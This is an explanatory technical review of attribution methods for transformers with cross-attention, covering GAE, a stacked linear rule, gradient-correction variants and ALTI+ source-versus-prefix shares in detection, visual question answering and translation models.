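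The baseline that *DEX-AR* calls CheferCAM computes a separate relevancy map for every generated token, takes the image columns of the last row, and adds up the results. It also sums over the heads before removing negative values, whereas the 2021 formula removes negative values first. In the three-patch example, summing first would remove the third patch from the heatmap.

*CREG* (2026) studies how vision-language models answer questions about spatial relations. It uses gradient-weighted rollout aimed at the relation in the answer, and reports that this method is among the strongest of the attribution methods it compares. *GLIMPSE* (2025) keeps the positive gradient weighting but weights each head by its importance instead of averaging all heads equally. It also weights each layer by the size of its gradients and by its depth. Scores reported for "the Chefer method" in different papers may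 therefore not be comparable.

Researchers working on detectors have moved towards other methods and now test faithfulness and localization separately, whereas the 2021 mask test combined them. *EIVE* (Xiang, Li and Dai, 2026) explains DETR and four related detectors by fusing the cross-attention maps of the decoder layers, without gradients. It cites GAE as prior work but does not include it in its comparison. It tests faithfulness by inserting or deleting image areas in order of their scores and measuring the detector's confidence, and localization by checking whether the highest score falls inside the annotated object.

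The two kinds of test can produce very different rankings. For DETR on COCO, a perturbation method called VPS had the best insertion score for class confidence, 0.238, but the highest point of its map fell inside the object only 28% of the time. ODAM, a gradient-based method for detectors, had a lower insertion score of 0.178, but its highest point fell inside the object 60% of the time. A mask test like the one from 2021 favors maps that fall on the object, so GAE's large lead on DETR masks can't replace a faithfulness test on the same model.

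The comparison between GAE and ODAM is disputed. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) reports that the ODAM paper used GAE as its main comparison for DETR and found that the two methods gave consistent heatmaps, but that ODAM could also explain a box's coordinates. *The Neglected Baseline* objects that this experiment used a demonstration version of DETR instead of the standard model.

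The evidence is less encouraging for models that still have separate cross-attention layers. In *Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis*, Wood, Karakuş and Eyüpoğlu (2026) examined a transformer that identifies mineral grains from two photographs of the same grain, taken in different kinds of polarized light and linked by cross-attention. They applied five attribution procedures, including a simplified adaptation of GAE's cross-attention rules, and got visibly different maps for the same input. They then compared deleting image areas in the order of each map with deleting them at random. The differences ranged from −0.043 to 0.057, and all 41 confidence intervals included zero. But the test used only 30 grains, compared with 10,000 questions for LXMERT, so it could easily have missed an advantage of the size GAE had there. The test also didn't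 cover GAE's full set of rules.

GAE can also fail for technical reasons. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), all 100 of the maps it produced were blank. The model could return its attention maps, but it calculated these copies separately from the values it passed to the next layer. The output did not depend on the copies, so no gradient reached them in any of the 24 layers, and every weighted map was zero. Capturing the attention weights inside the layer, where the model uses them, should solve the problem, but the study did not test this.

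## Separate linear accounts for each source

In a May 2026 preprint, Cui and colleagues keep most of GAE's procedure but replace its disputed rule for cross-attention. They aim to record how much content from each source ends up in a token's final vector, and they keep separate records for the two sources throughout.

### Deriving the rule from stacked streams

The new rule follows from listing both streams in one sequence. With q again for the stream that supplies the queries and k for the other, the four relevancy maps form a single matrix:

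R = [R_qq R_qk; R_kq R_kk]

Before the first layer, this is an identity matrix. A cross-attention layer leaves stream k unchanged. Each token of stream q keeps its own content through the residual connection and takes in content from stream k according to the weighted map Ā. The whole layer is therefore

M = [I Ā; 0 I]

and multiplying M by R gives the updates for stream q:

R_qq ← R_qq + Ā · R_kq

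R_qk ← R_qk + Ā · R_kk

The first update is GAE's rule (11). The second replaces GAE's rule (10), which rescales both self-attention records and adds (R̄_qq)ᵀ · Ā · R̄_kk. For a self-attention layer in stream q, the upper left block of M is I + Ā and the upper right block is zero, which gives GAE's rules (6) and (7). LXMERT computes both directions of cross-attention at once, so its M has a weighted map in both off-diagonal blocks.

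Cui and colleagues' equation for heterogenous layers has I + Ā where this derivation has Ā. In a cross-attention layer, Ā usually isn't square, so the sum is undefined. In a type C layer, Ā is square and the sum is defined, but it would count the residual connection twice. The preprint also states that the method with positive gradients is equivalent to GAE without the rescaling and with R_qk + Ā · R_kk as the cross-attention update. That update uses Ā without adding I, so the extra I is probably a notation error.

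In the earlier example with two words and two regions, the linear rule gives the first word these image scores:

0.4 × (1.1, 0.3) + 0.1 × (0.2, 1.2) = (0.46, 0.24)

This is a split of 66% to 34%, compared with 53% to 47% under GAE and 80% to 20% in the cross-attention map alone. Most of the difference from GAE comes from GAE's rescaling of the image record. Adding only that rescaling to the linear rule would give a split of 55% to 45%, while adding only the transposed text factor would give 64% to 36%.

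The transposed factor matters more for the second word, which puts no attention on the first region. The linear rule gives that region a score of 0.04 for the second word, all from mixing in the image encoder. GAE gives the region 0.45, of which 0.275 comes from what the first word attended to.

Without the rescaling, the linear rule treats the encoder's outputs as almost unmixed when gradients are small. Small gradients also make it risky to compare the two sources' totals. The first word's row contains 1.4 for text and 0.7 for the image, so the image appears to supply a third of the content. If the maps were 100 times smaller, the image's share would be 0.5%, because the word's own starting value of 1 doesn't shrink with the gradients.

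### An earlier stacked method

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation*, had already used one stacked matrix for models with cross-attention. Their update is

R ← αR + β [0 Ā; 0 I] · R, with α + β = 1

A query token's new record combines a share α of its old record with a share β from the other stream. The other stream's rows stay the same because α and β sum to 1. Each row of Ā is also scaled to sum to 1, so the rows of R always sum to 1.

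The method estimates α for each layer by multiplying the vectors that enter the layer by their gradients, doing the same for the vectors that attention produces, and comparing the positive parts of the two results. If α were 0.5 in every layer of the two-word example, the first word's image scores would split 55% to 45%. If it were 0.8, they would split 70% to 30%, and the image would account for 20% of the word's total. But α is an average over all tokens in a layer, so it can't distinguish a word that depends on the image from one that doesn't.

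Huang and colleagues also use the transposed product from GAE's rule (10), but in a separate matrix that records which input words interacted with which input regions. The transpose makes more sense there because the rows of that matrix refer to input words. GAE adds a similar product to R_qk, whose rows refer to the words' current vectors.

To test the method, they attached a small trained network to CLIP's frozen image and text encoders. One version joined the streams, and another linked them by cross-attention. They report that the method outperformed earlier ones in perturbation tests on visual question answering and image captioning.

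Cui and colleagues don't include this method in their review. They chose GAE and ODAM as baselines because, of the ten methods they examined, only these two could natively handle models with heterogeneous attention. That finding applies only to those ten methods. Besides the stacked method, Ferrando and colleagues had published an attribution method for translation models in 2022. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Local Interpretation of Transformer Based on Linear Decomposition*, also evaluated their method on machine translation. The comparison with only two baselines therefore leaves out the method most similar to the new rule.

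### Positive, complete and absolute gradients

GAE discards negative products of attention weight and gradient. Attention weights are never negative, so this is the same as setting negative gradients to zero, which Cui and colleagues call positive correction. They also offer complete correction, which keeps the gradient's sign, and absolute correction, which uses only its size. These are the results for the earlier example with three patches and two heads:

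| Correction | Weighted map | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | average of G⁺ ⊙ A | 0.035 | 0.09 | 0.025 |
| Complete | average of G ⊙ A | 0.015 | 0.07 | −0.135 |
| Absolute | average of \|G\| ⊙ A | 0.055 | 0.11 | 0.185 |

The third patch is weak evidence for the answer under positive correction and strong evidence against it under complete correction. Under absolute correction, it scores highest of all the patches because it has a large effect in one head and the direction of that effect doesn't count.

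Absolute correction is unsuitable for explaining why a model chose one class over another. In *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, a companion paper on image classifiers with only self-attention, Cui, Fan and Chen (2026) found that absolute correction highlighted recognisable objects and ignored the background, but did not separate the classes. They use it to study what the encoder attends to before classification.

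For DETR, absolute correction highlighted only the detected object. Cui and colleagues infer that DETR's feature extraction filters for the target instead of first extracting every object. This can be true only of the decoder, because the encoder processes the image before any object query is involved, and all 100 queries use the same encoder output. The map may look selective just because it comes from one query's row.

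They also applied absolute correction to LXMERT's type A layers. For the question, they read the classification token's row, which highlighted the words that carried the main meaning. The image stream has no such token, so they summed the attention each region received, which highlighted the main objects. They conclude that LXMERT first extracts features from each stream and then aligns the two. The architecture already keeps the streams separate in the first stage, but the maps add some detail about what each encoder emphasizes.

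Complete correction keeps the most information, and Cui and colleagues argue that positive and negative contributions from different layers will combine into a more accurate result. However, the method multiplies maps from successive layers, so two negative values can turn evidence against an answer into evidence for it. Suppose a region passes content to a word with a weighted value of −0.2, and the word passes it to the classification token with a value of −0.3. The product is +0.06, so the region appears to support the answer. But the gradient in the first layer already includes the effect of later layers, so its negative sign already meant that the contribution counted against the answer.

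### Comparing two answers

Complete correction often gave unclear heatmaps when the gradients came from a single answer's logit, the raw score that the classifier assigns to an answer. Cui and colleagues got clearer maps from the difference between two logits, z₁ − z₂. If a softmax turns the logits into probabilities, this difference has an exact meaning:

z₁ − z₂ = log(p₁ / p₂)

Anything that raises the logits for "yes" and "no" equally has no effect on the difference between them. Suppose attending more to a zebra would raise the logit for "yes" by 0.9 and the logit for "no" by 0.2. Attending more to the grass would raise both by 0.5, and attending more to an elephant would raise "yes" by 0.1 and "no" by 0.4. All three count towards "yes" if we look only at its logit. But their effects on the difference, "yes" minus "no", are 0.7 for the zebra, 0 for the grass and −0.3 for the elephant,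 so the grass has no effect and the elephant counts towards "no".

This cancellation is a simpler explanation for the unclear maps than the preprint's, which is that other outputs help determine the direction of the gradient. The gradient of a raw logit has no term for the other logits, but it does include effects that the answers share, which are irrelevant to the choice between them.

In one of the preprint's examples, LXMERT was given a picture of a zebra and an elephant. Asked "is there a zebra?", it answered "yes", and the difference map showed the zebra's regions supporting "yes" and the elephant's supporting "no". Asked about a zebra and a dog, it answered "no", although each animal's regions supported the same answer as before. Cui and colleagues interpret this as the model recognising that the elephant is not a dog, and conclude that the model's logic is correct.

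The maps are also compatible with cruder reasoning. An elephant is no evidence against a zebra elsewhere in the picture, so a model that reasoned soundly would have no reason to count it towards "no" in the first question. LXMERT may compare each region with the words and lower the score for "yes" when a region doesn't match. The second answer depends on there being no dog anywhere in the image, which no single region can show. Removing the elephant and measuring the change in the logit difference would help test these readings, but the preprint presents only the maps.

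The companion paper has better evidence for complete correction, though only for self-attention. Cui and colleagues took 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and joined a picture of a zebra to each. They used complete correction and GAE to explain the class of the original photograph, and compared the explanations in perturbation tests. The two methods performed similarly when the tests removed the most relevant patches first, but complete correction did clearly better when they removed the least relevant first. It gave the zebra negative scores, so the test removed the zebra early and recognition of the original class improved. The test suits complete correction because every image contains a competing object, but it does measure the model's behaviour.

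The companion paper also used differences between logits to investigate an error. A classifier had labelled a photograph "bald eagle" although the dataset's label was "kite". The difference map showed that the model associated the bird's white head, the bald eagle's best-known feature, with "kite". This led the researchers to check the training images, where they found many bald eagles labelled "kite".

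Both papers allow ratios such as z₁ / z₂ in place of the difference, as long as the formula guides the gradient effectively. The difference always gives the gradients of z₁ and z₂ coefficients of 1 and −1, but the ratio's coefficients depend on the values of z₁ and z₂. If z₁ is 10 and z₂ is 2, the gradient of the ratio is 0.5 times the gradient of z₁ minus 2.5 times the gradient of z₂, so the second answer has five times the influence of the first. If z₂ is −2, the gradient of z₁ has a negative coefficient, and evidence for the first answer appears as evidence against it.

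### The dispute over the DETR masks

Cui and colleagues repeated the 2021 mask test on DETR and found that the usual cut-off favoured GAE. They then multiplied the cut-off from Otsu's method by 0.3 and ran the test again. The table shows average precision and average recall for all objects in the test:

| Method | Precision, Otsu | Recall, Otsu | Precision, 0.3 × Otsu | Recall, 0.3 × Otsu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
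| GAE | 13.1 | 19.3 | 7.1 | 11.3 |
| Linear rule, positive | 11.6 | 18.0 | 8.9 | 13.6 |
| Linear rule, absolute | 8.0 | 14.7 | 9.1 | 14.5 |
| Linear rule, positive, with rescaling | 13.2 | 19.4 | 7.3 | 11.7 |
| ODAM | 1.9 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 4.6 |

In the version with rescaling, they applied GAE's normalization to the encoder's record and left the rest of the linear rule unchanged. Its heatmaps looked like GAE's, and it scored highest at the standard cut-off. They call this step a "noise link" and conclude that noise improves the result because noisy maps do better under Otsu's method.

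Combined with the 2021 ablation, their figures show which part of GAE is responsible for its lead:

| Average precision on DETR, Otsu cut-off | With transposed query factor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| With rescaling | 13.1 | 13.2 |
| Without rescaling | 11.7 | 11.6 |

Rescaling adds 1.4 or 1.6 points, while the query factor raises or lowers the score by 0.1. The numbers come from two papers, but the comparison is probably fair because the GAE results in the 2026 preprint match the 2021 results to the decimal. The ablation by Chefer and colleagues could not isolate the transposed factor, but these figures suggest it is unnecessary, at least on this test.

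Rescaling gives the encoder's mixing as much weight as each token's own content, which spreads scores to the image tokens that the encoder drew on. This spread isn't random, so "noise" is a questionable name for it. Equal weight is an assumption and could be wrong, but the same is true of the linear rule, which almost ignores mixing when gradients are small. If each layer preserves 80% of a token's content, as roughly assumed earlier, only 26% would remain after DETR's six encoder layers, and equal weight would understate the mixing.

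The two cut-offs suit maps of different breadth. Suppose an object covers five of ten image tokens. If a concentrated map gives those five tokens values of 1.0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and each background token 0.05, Otsu's method would separate the first token from the other nine, so the mask would cover a fifth of the object. If a broad map gives the object's tokens values of 1.0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, and each background token 0.3, Otsu's method would find the object exactly.

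Cut-offs halfway between the two groups are 0.7 for the concentrated map and 0.5 for the broad one. Multiplying these cut-offs by 0.3 lowers them to 0.21 and 0.15. The concentrated map now produces a perfect mask and the broad map's mask covers the entire image, so the ranking has reversed although neither map has changed.

Cui and colleagues chose 0.3 because the resulting masks looked most like the heatmaps. By then they had already judged which heatmaps were more accurate, and they did not report results for a range of cut-offs. The lower cut-off also made most of the attention-based masks worse. Even the linear rule with positive correction fell from 11.6 to 8.9, and only absolute correction improved. When each method is given the better of its two cut-offs, the versions with rescaling still score highest, at 13.1 and 13.2, compared with 11.6 for the best version without it.

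Their other evidence is a visual comparison on example images from the 2021 paper, which they used to avoid suspicion of picking favourable ones. GAE faintly highlighted a second cat when explaining the detection of the first, and highlighted a pizza when explaining the detection of an oven. The linear rule produced cleaner maps in both cases, which are easier to read but may still omit something the model used. A pizza may help a detector recognise an oven, and a second cat can affect the detection of the first because object queries suppress one another's duplicates. Deleting the pizza and recording the oven's score would address this directly, but the preprint contains no such test for DETR.

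### ODAM as a baseline

ODAM did badly in the mask tests, but it works so differently that the comparison says little about rules for cross-attention. Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, adapted Grad-CAM to explain individual detections. For a predicted value Y and the channels Fₖ of a convolutional feature map, the heatmap is

H = max(0, Σₖ smooth(∂Y/∂Fₖ) ⊙ Fₖ)

Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over the whole image, so its heat map for one person highlights every person. ODAM keeps the gradient at each position and only smooths it locally, which lets it separate one person from another. For DETR, Zhao and Chan take the feature map F from the last stage of the convolutional network that runs before the transformer. The gradient passes back through all the attention layers without a special rule for any of them. ODAM therefore works with DETR, but it doesn't trace how information moved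 between the streams.

Most of ODAM's own tests used convolutional detectors, so its low scores on DETR don't contradict them. The mask test on one of these detectors, FCOS, measured intersection over union at a range of cut-offs. ODAM's best value was 0.421, at a cut-off of 0.1. The best value for D-RISE, which explains detections by masking random parts of the image, was 0.249, at 0.7. Averaged over the range, the two were almost equal, with 0.163 for ODAM and 0.157 for D-RISE. A comparison at one cut-off could have made either method look much better, and both sides' results on DETR have this problem.

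Zhao and Chan also have evidence that cleaner maps need not be more faithful. They trained FCOS further to give more distinct heatmaps for different objects. The share of the heatmap that fell on the wrong objects dropped slightly, from 19.5% to 18.7%, but the faithfulness scores worsened. They went from 72.68 to 74.45 in the deletion test, where lower is better, and from 50.33 to 46.66 in the insertion test, where higher is better. The extra training also changed the detector, so the two sets of maps explain different models. Still, Zhao and Chan suggest that the trade-off arises because a map confined to one object leaves out the context, which would apply to DETR too.

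### Results on LXMERT

On LXMERT, Cui and colleagues again rely mainly on visual comparison. They report that the linear rule with positive correction gave heatmaps similar to GAE's, with slightly less background. They also ran the perturbation test on 10,000 questions but present the results for reference only, and they acknowledge that the test does not fully show the advantage they claim, especially when it removes the least relevant image regions first.

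This result is unsurprising given the 2021 ablation, in which removing the rescaling made GAE slightly worse in that order and slightly better in the other. The linear rule also omits rescaling, so it should show the same pattern.

Cui and colleagues support their distrust of such tests by claiming that the 2021 paper's results conflict in the same way. They say its example images favour GAE, while its test that removes LXMERT's most relevant image regions first favours Transformer Attribution. But in the 2021 paper's appendix, GAE leads that test by 1.65 points and also leads when the order is reversed.

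Cui and colleagues infer their method's advantage on text from the image results. They argue that people can't judge text heatmaps directly, because the scores combine meaning and grammar, and that the method processes both streams in essentially the same way. But LXMERT's text scores come mostly from self-attention, where the linear rule with positive correction and GAE use identical formulas. In the 2021 ablation, removing the rescaling, or removing the self-attention factors from rule (10), changed the text scores by at most 0.06 points. With positive correction, the linear rule therefore probably has at most a tiny advantage on text.

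## Contribution vectors and the shares of source and prefix

GAE and the linear rule both start from attention weights and correct them with gradients. Researchers in machine translation have instead measured the vectors that attention adds to a token. They use these vectors to estimate how much of the next word's representation comes from the source sentence and how much from the prefix, the part of the translation already generated.

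### Why weight is not contribution

If f(xⱼ) is the vector of token j after multiplication by the value and output matrices, one attention head adds this sum to token i:

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) proposed measuring each token's contribution by the length of its term, ‖Aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖. For example, a token with a weight of 0.7 and a vector of length 0.01 contributes 0.007, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 2 contributes 0.2, almost 30 times as much.

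This norm-based analysis found that BERT's separator tokens generally add small vectors, even though they receive very large attention weights. The rank correlation between a token's weight and the length of its vector was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary tokens, so for separators, short vectors largely offset the large weights. BERT also gives common words shorter vectors. The correlation between a word's frequency rank and its vector length was 0.75, but the correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06, so a heatmap of the weights would not show this effect.

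Measuring a token's contribution by the length of its vector ignores direction. If two tokens contribute (5, 0) and (−5, 0), each vector has a length of 5, but their sum is zero.

### Turning vectors into shares

*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) takes vector direction into account with a method called ALTI, for models with only self-attention. ALTI first writes the output of an attention block as a sum of vectors, one per input token.

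Layer normalization is the obstacle, because it acts on the whole sum at once. It subtracts the mean of the components, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies by learned scales γ and adds a learned constant. Only the division by σ isn't linear. ALTI uses the value of σ that the model computed for this input and treats it as a fixed number, which gives a linear map:

L(u) = γ ⊙ (u − mean(u)) / σ

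If Fᵢ(xⱼ) is what token j adds to token i over all heads, the block's output is

yᵢ = Σⱼ Tᵢ(xⱼ) + constants

where Tᵢ(xⱼ) = L(Fᵢ(xⱼ)) for every other token and Tᵢ(xᵢ) = L(Fᵢ(xᵢ) + xᵢ) for the token itself. The residual connection is part of the token's own term, so ALTI doesn't need rollout's assumption that it supplies half of the result.

The sum is exact for the given input, but it doesn't predict what would happen if a token were removed, since the removal would also change σ and the attention weights. ALTI treats those weights as fixed too, so it measures the content that tokens supply through the value route and not their influence on where the model attends.

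Each vector's score depends on how close it is to the output. ALTI uses the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between components:

dᵢⱼ = ‖yᵢ − Tᵢ(xⱼ)‖₁

cᵢⱼ = max(0, ‖yᵢ‖₁ − dᵢⱼ) / Σₖ max(0, ‖yᵢ‖₁ − dᵢₖ)

A zero vector is ‖yᵢ‖₁ away from the output and scores 0. The division makes each token's row of scores add up to 1. Ferrando and colleagues preferred the ℓ₁ distance to the Euclidean distance because a few components of a transformer's vectors tend to be extremely large and would dominate if squared.

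ALTI then multiplies the matrices of scores across layers, as rollout does with attention weights. On BERT and two related text encoders, it scored better on comprehensiveness and sufficiency than the gradient methods and rollout on all four datasets. Its advantage in comprehensiveness was small for short sentences and larger for long reviews. Both measures are computed by deleting words, so these results are evidence about faithfulness, though only for self-attention.

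### The residual connection as a contributor

Ferrando and colleagues extended the method to translation models under the name ALTI+. A decoder layer has two attention blocks, and ALTI+ decomposes them separately. For self-attention among the prefix tokens, it uses ALTI unchanged. The cross-attention block adds vectors from the encoder outputs eⱼ to the residual s, which is the vector that the self-attention block has just produced:

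y = L(s) + Σⱼ L(F(eⱼ)) + constants

In cross-attention, the decoder token isn't among the keys, so the residual can't be part of any source token's term. ALTI+ therefore gives the residual its own term and score. The residual's share of the output and the shares of the source tokens add up to 1.

Suppose the output is (6, 4), which has a Manhattan length of 10, and the constants are zero:

| Contributor | Attention weight | Transformed vector | Distance to output | Share |
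|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source token 1 | 0.2 | (4, 0.5) | 5.5 | 0.45 |
| Source token 2 | 0.1 | (0.5, 1) | 8.5 | 0.15 |
| End-of-sentence marker | 0.7 | (0, 0) | 10 | 0 |
| Residual | none | (1.5, 2.5) | 6 | 0.40 |

The marker has most of the attention weight but a share of 0. The calculation also depends on direction. A vector of (−1, 1) is longer than that of source token 2, but it would score 0 because its distance from the output is 10.

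In this example, every component of the vectors lies between zero and the output's corresponding component, so the shares are the vectors' Manhattan lengths divided by 10. The score is harder to defend when a vector overshoots the output. The vector (12, 8) is twice the output, so it is as far from the output as a zero vector is. It would also score 0, even though it points in the same direction as the output.

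The residual's share belongs to the prefix, because s consists of what the decoder's self-attention collected. If the self-attention block took 0.7 from one prefix token and 0.3 from another, ALTI+ divides the 0.40 in the same proportion, into 0.28 and 0.12. The layer's complete row is then 0.45 and 0.15 for the source and 0.28 and 0.12 for the prefix, and its entries sum to 1.

### Aggregation through encoder and decoder

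These shares refer to the vectors that enter the layer. To get back to the input words, ALTI+ first multiplies the matrices of all encoder layers into one matrix, E, which gives the share of each source word in each encoder output. If S(l) and P(l) contain the source and prefix shares of decoder layer l, the source scores R build up as

R(1) = S(1) · E

R(l) = P(l) · R(l−1) + S(l) · E

The first term is source content that earlier layers have put into the prefix positions, which makes later self-attention type C. The second term is what the layer takes directly from the encoder. The product P(L) · … · P(1) gives the scores of the prefix words themselves.

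Suppose the row above belongs to the second decoder layer and E is [0.8 0.2; 0.3 0.7]. The direct part is 0.45 × (0.8, 0.2) + 0.15 × (0.3, 0.7) = (0.405, 0.195). If the first layer assigned source scores of (0.2, 0.1) to the first prefix position and (0.3, 0.3) to the second, the prefix route adds 0.28 × (0.2, 0.1) + 0.12 × (0.3, 0.3) = (0.092, 0.064). The totals for the two source words are 0.497 and 0.259, or about 76% together, although the layer itself took only 60% from the encoder.

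This has the same form as the linear rule of Cui and colleagues, but it uses measured shares instead of gradient-weighted attention and a measured residual instead of the identity matrix. Kibria and colleagues observe that explanation research has not examined such residual connections thoroughly, although they carry a significant share of the information.

The encoder matrix shows how much of an encoder output comes from the source word at the same position. This share was 41% in a six-layer German–English model and more than 47% in a twelve-layer multilingual model. GAE's rescaling assumes that a token's own content and its context contribute equally, which is quite close to these figures. However, both figures come from translation encoders, and DETR's image encoder may mix its tokens more or less.

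### Agreement with human alignments

Ferrando and colleagues checked the cross-attention scores against 508 German–English sentence pairs in which people had marked the corresponding words. The shares in the decoder's fifth layer had an error rate of 38.8%, nearly 9 points lower than raw attention weights. Scores based on vector length, with the residual and normalization included, had an error rate of 42.5%.

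A much simpler correction does about as well. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, took the raw weights and set those on the end-of-sentence marker and the final punctuation mark to zero. They also tried weighting each head by its importance to the prediction. The results below come from the same language pair and the same set of alignments:

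| Scores | Error, word about to be written | Error, word just written |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Vector lengths | 41.4 | 25.0 |
| Raw weights, end tokens masked | 39.3 | 23.5 |
| End tokens masked, heads weighted | 38.5 | 22.1 |
| ALTI+ shares | 38.8 | not reported |

In the first column, the last three methods differ by less than the variation between training runs, which is over a percentage point. Most of ALTI+'s improvement on this test therefore seems to come from discounting the end tokens. ALTI+ does this without anyone having to specify the tokens, and it also measures the residual, which masking can't do.

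The two columns differ because the decoder takes the word it has just written as input when it predicts the next one. Kobayashi and colleagues found that in the early layers, cross-attention points to the source word that corresponds to the word just written, and in the later layers to the one that corresponds to the next word. The errors are lower for the word just written, but they are less informative about the prediction.

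Neither column measures faithfulness. In one of Ferrando and Costa-jussà's examples, the model translates a German greeting as "ladies and gentlemen". An annotator links "gentlemen" to its German counterpart, but the model can predict the word largely from the prefix "ladies and". Because the human alignments cover only the source, an attribution that correctly showed the prefix's influence would not score higher for it.

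### Attention to the end of the sentence

Attention to the end tokens lets the decoder skip the source, because the softmax weights must sum to one and weight on a near-zero vector adds almost nothing. Ferrando and Costa-jussà trained the same translation model five times and found that it always used a common token this way. The token was the end-of-sentence marker in four runs and the final full stop in the fifth.

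To test which words depend on the prefix, they also added slight random noise to the source words' vectors, left the prefix intact, and measured how much the predicted word's probability varied. They then added noise to the prefix and left the source intact. Words that were sensitive to noise in the prefix, such as "gentlemen", tended to have high attention to the end tokens. Across the dataset, 49.1% of prepositions and similar words put more than half of their attention on these tokens, compared with 24% of nouns, 12.4% of verbs and 6.8% of numbers. A number is hard to guess from the preceding words, so the model has to get it from the source.

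Ferrando and colleagues found a strong correlation between this attention and the residual's share in almost every decoder layer, but part of it follows from arithmetic. If the marker's vector is close to zero, any weight that moves to it shrinks the source's contribution and raises the residual's share. The noise test is better evidence that attention moves to the marker when the prefix is what matters.

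The last pieces of a split word often attend to the end tokens too. The surname "Burtone", for example, is split into "bur", "t" and "one". The first piece depends almost entirely on the source, while the later ones also draw on the pieces before them. *Context-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Large Speech Foundation Models* (2025) found a similar pattern without attribution, in a speech model that switches off some of its modules for each output token. Over about 58,000 tokens of German speech recognition, cross-attention stayed on more often for tokens that begin a word than for those that continue one.

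### Source share and hallucination

A translation model hallucinates when it produces fluent text that has little to do with the source, so the source's share should drop when this happens. To provoke hallucinations, Ferrando and colleagues inserted an unknown-word token into the prefix. They counted a case as a hallucination if the normal translation scored at least 20 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, and the translation with the inserted token scored no more than 3. In these cases, the source share fell and the model made little use of the source.

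The shares always add up to 1, which makes the fall in the source's share ambiguous. If the source contributes 6 units and the prefix 4, the source has 60%. If the prefix then contributes 14 and the source still 6, the source's share drops to 30% although its contribution hasn't changed. An inserted token that disrupts the prefix could have this effect. The experiment also doesn't show how the share behaves in hallucinations that arise without interference.

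The multilingual model had a noticeably lower source share when it translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa than in the opposite direction. Translation between English and French or Spanish, for which far more training data exist, didn't show this drop. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that a prefix in a language the model knows poorly acts like the disturbed prefix in the hallucination test, but they call for further research. Word structure could also contribute, since Zulu and Xhosa form long words that a tokenizer is likely to break into many pieces. In any language, the model relies more on the prefix when it predicts a piece that continues a word.

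### Feed-forward blocks and the choice of word

ALTI+ leaves out the feed-forward blocks. These can amplify some of what attention brought in and suppress the rest, so a source word with a share of 0.45 after cross-attention might matter much less after the feed-forward block. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* tested this on sentences in which a single cue word determines the grammatical form of a hidden word. Length-based scores that included the residual and normalization but stopped before the feed-forward block made BERT appear unable to use the cue. Value Zeroing, which recomputes the whole layer, showed that BERT did use it. ALTI's scores for single layers were also poor at identifying the cue, though multiplying them across layers helped.

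ALTI+ also leaves out the final softmax over the vocabulary. It explains the decoder's last vector, which the model uses to calculate the probability of every possible next word, so all of those words get the same attribution. If "bank" and "shore" are almost equally likely, the scores can't show which source word made the model favor one over the other. Gradient methods such as GAE avoid this problem because they start from a chosen output.

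A later method, ALTI-Logit, connects the scores to a particular word. The raw score of word w is the dot product of the last vector with a learned vector for w, so it is also a sum over everything that the layers added. ALTI-Logit writes it as

score of w = Σₜ Rₜ + Σₗ Mₗ

where Rₜ is the part that attention carried from input token t, and Mₗ is what the feed-forward block of layer l added. The second sum is no longer missing, but ALTI-Logit doesn't trace it back to the input, so part of the prediction remains unassigned.

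*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares it with forms of relevance propagation. The paper uses each method to explain why a model preferred a singular verb to a plural one, or the reverse, and checks how highly the method ranked the verb's subject. A score of 1 means the subject always ranked first.

| Model | ALTI-Logit | AttnLRP (relevance propagation) |
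|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.56 | 0.76 |

The ranking reverses between two families of language model with broadly similar components, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. In their example heatmaps for the smaller Llama model, ALTI-Logit also gave high importance to the special token at the start of the text. None of these models has cross-attention. The results suggest that a method validated on one translation model may not work as well on another architecture.

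The labels need care too. An earlier evaluation took the first subject in each sentence as the correct one, which is wrong when a sentence has several clauses. It gave ALTI-Logit a score of about 0.60 on GPT2-small, while Arras and colleagues found 0.81.

### Shares in speech and audio-visual models

Alastruey, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2024) also used ALTI+ to study how speech translation models learn. In *Unveiling the Role of Pretraining in Direct Speech Translation*, they measured the source share throughout training. In a text translation model, and in a speech model whose encoder had first learned to transcribe, the source share stabilized at about 65% after some 6,000 training updates. In a speech model trained from scratch, it took about 30,000 updates to stabilize and never reached the same level. They think this model learns to predict words from the prefix while its encoder is still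 useless, and that this reliance on the prefix is hard to undo later.

They therefore altered the residual connection around cross-attention so that the model had to use the source from the start:

output = 0.65 × LN(cross-attention) + 0.35 × LN(residual)

Here LN is layer normalization, which gives both vectors the same length before the weighting. For English to German, the BLEU score of the model trained from scratch rose from 20.4 to 22.2, nearly matching the pretrained model's 22.4.

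The choice of 0.65 doesn't follow from the measurement, though. The source's share was 65% after all decoder layers, but the new formula applies 0.65 in each layer. Under ALTI+'s multiplication, a prefix share of 0.35 per layer would leave the prefix with 0.2% after six layers. For the prefix to keep 35%, the residual would need a share of about 84% in each layer. The experiment supports making the model use its encoder early, but it doesn't show that 65% is the best share. Equal weights with the same normalization already gave 21.6.

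More recent studies report similar shares but calculate them differently. *Listening or Reading?* (2025) examines speech translation models that write a transcript before the translation, so a translated word can draw on the speech, the transcript, or the preceding translation. It uses Value Zeroing, sums the scores within each of these three regions, and tracks the shares across layers.

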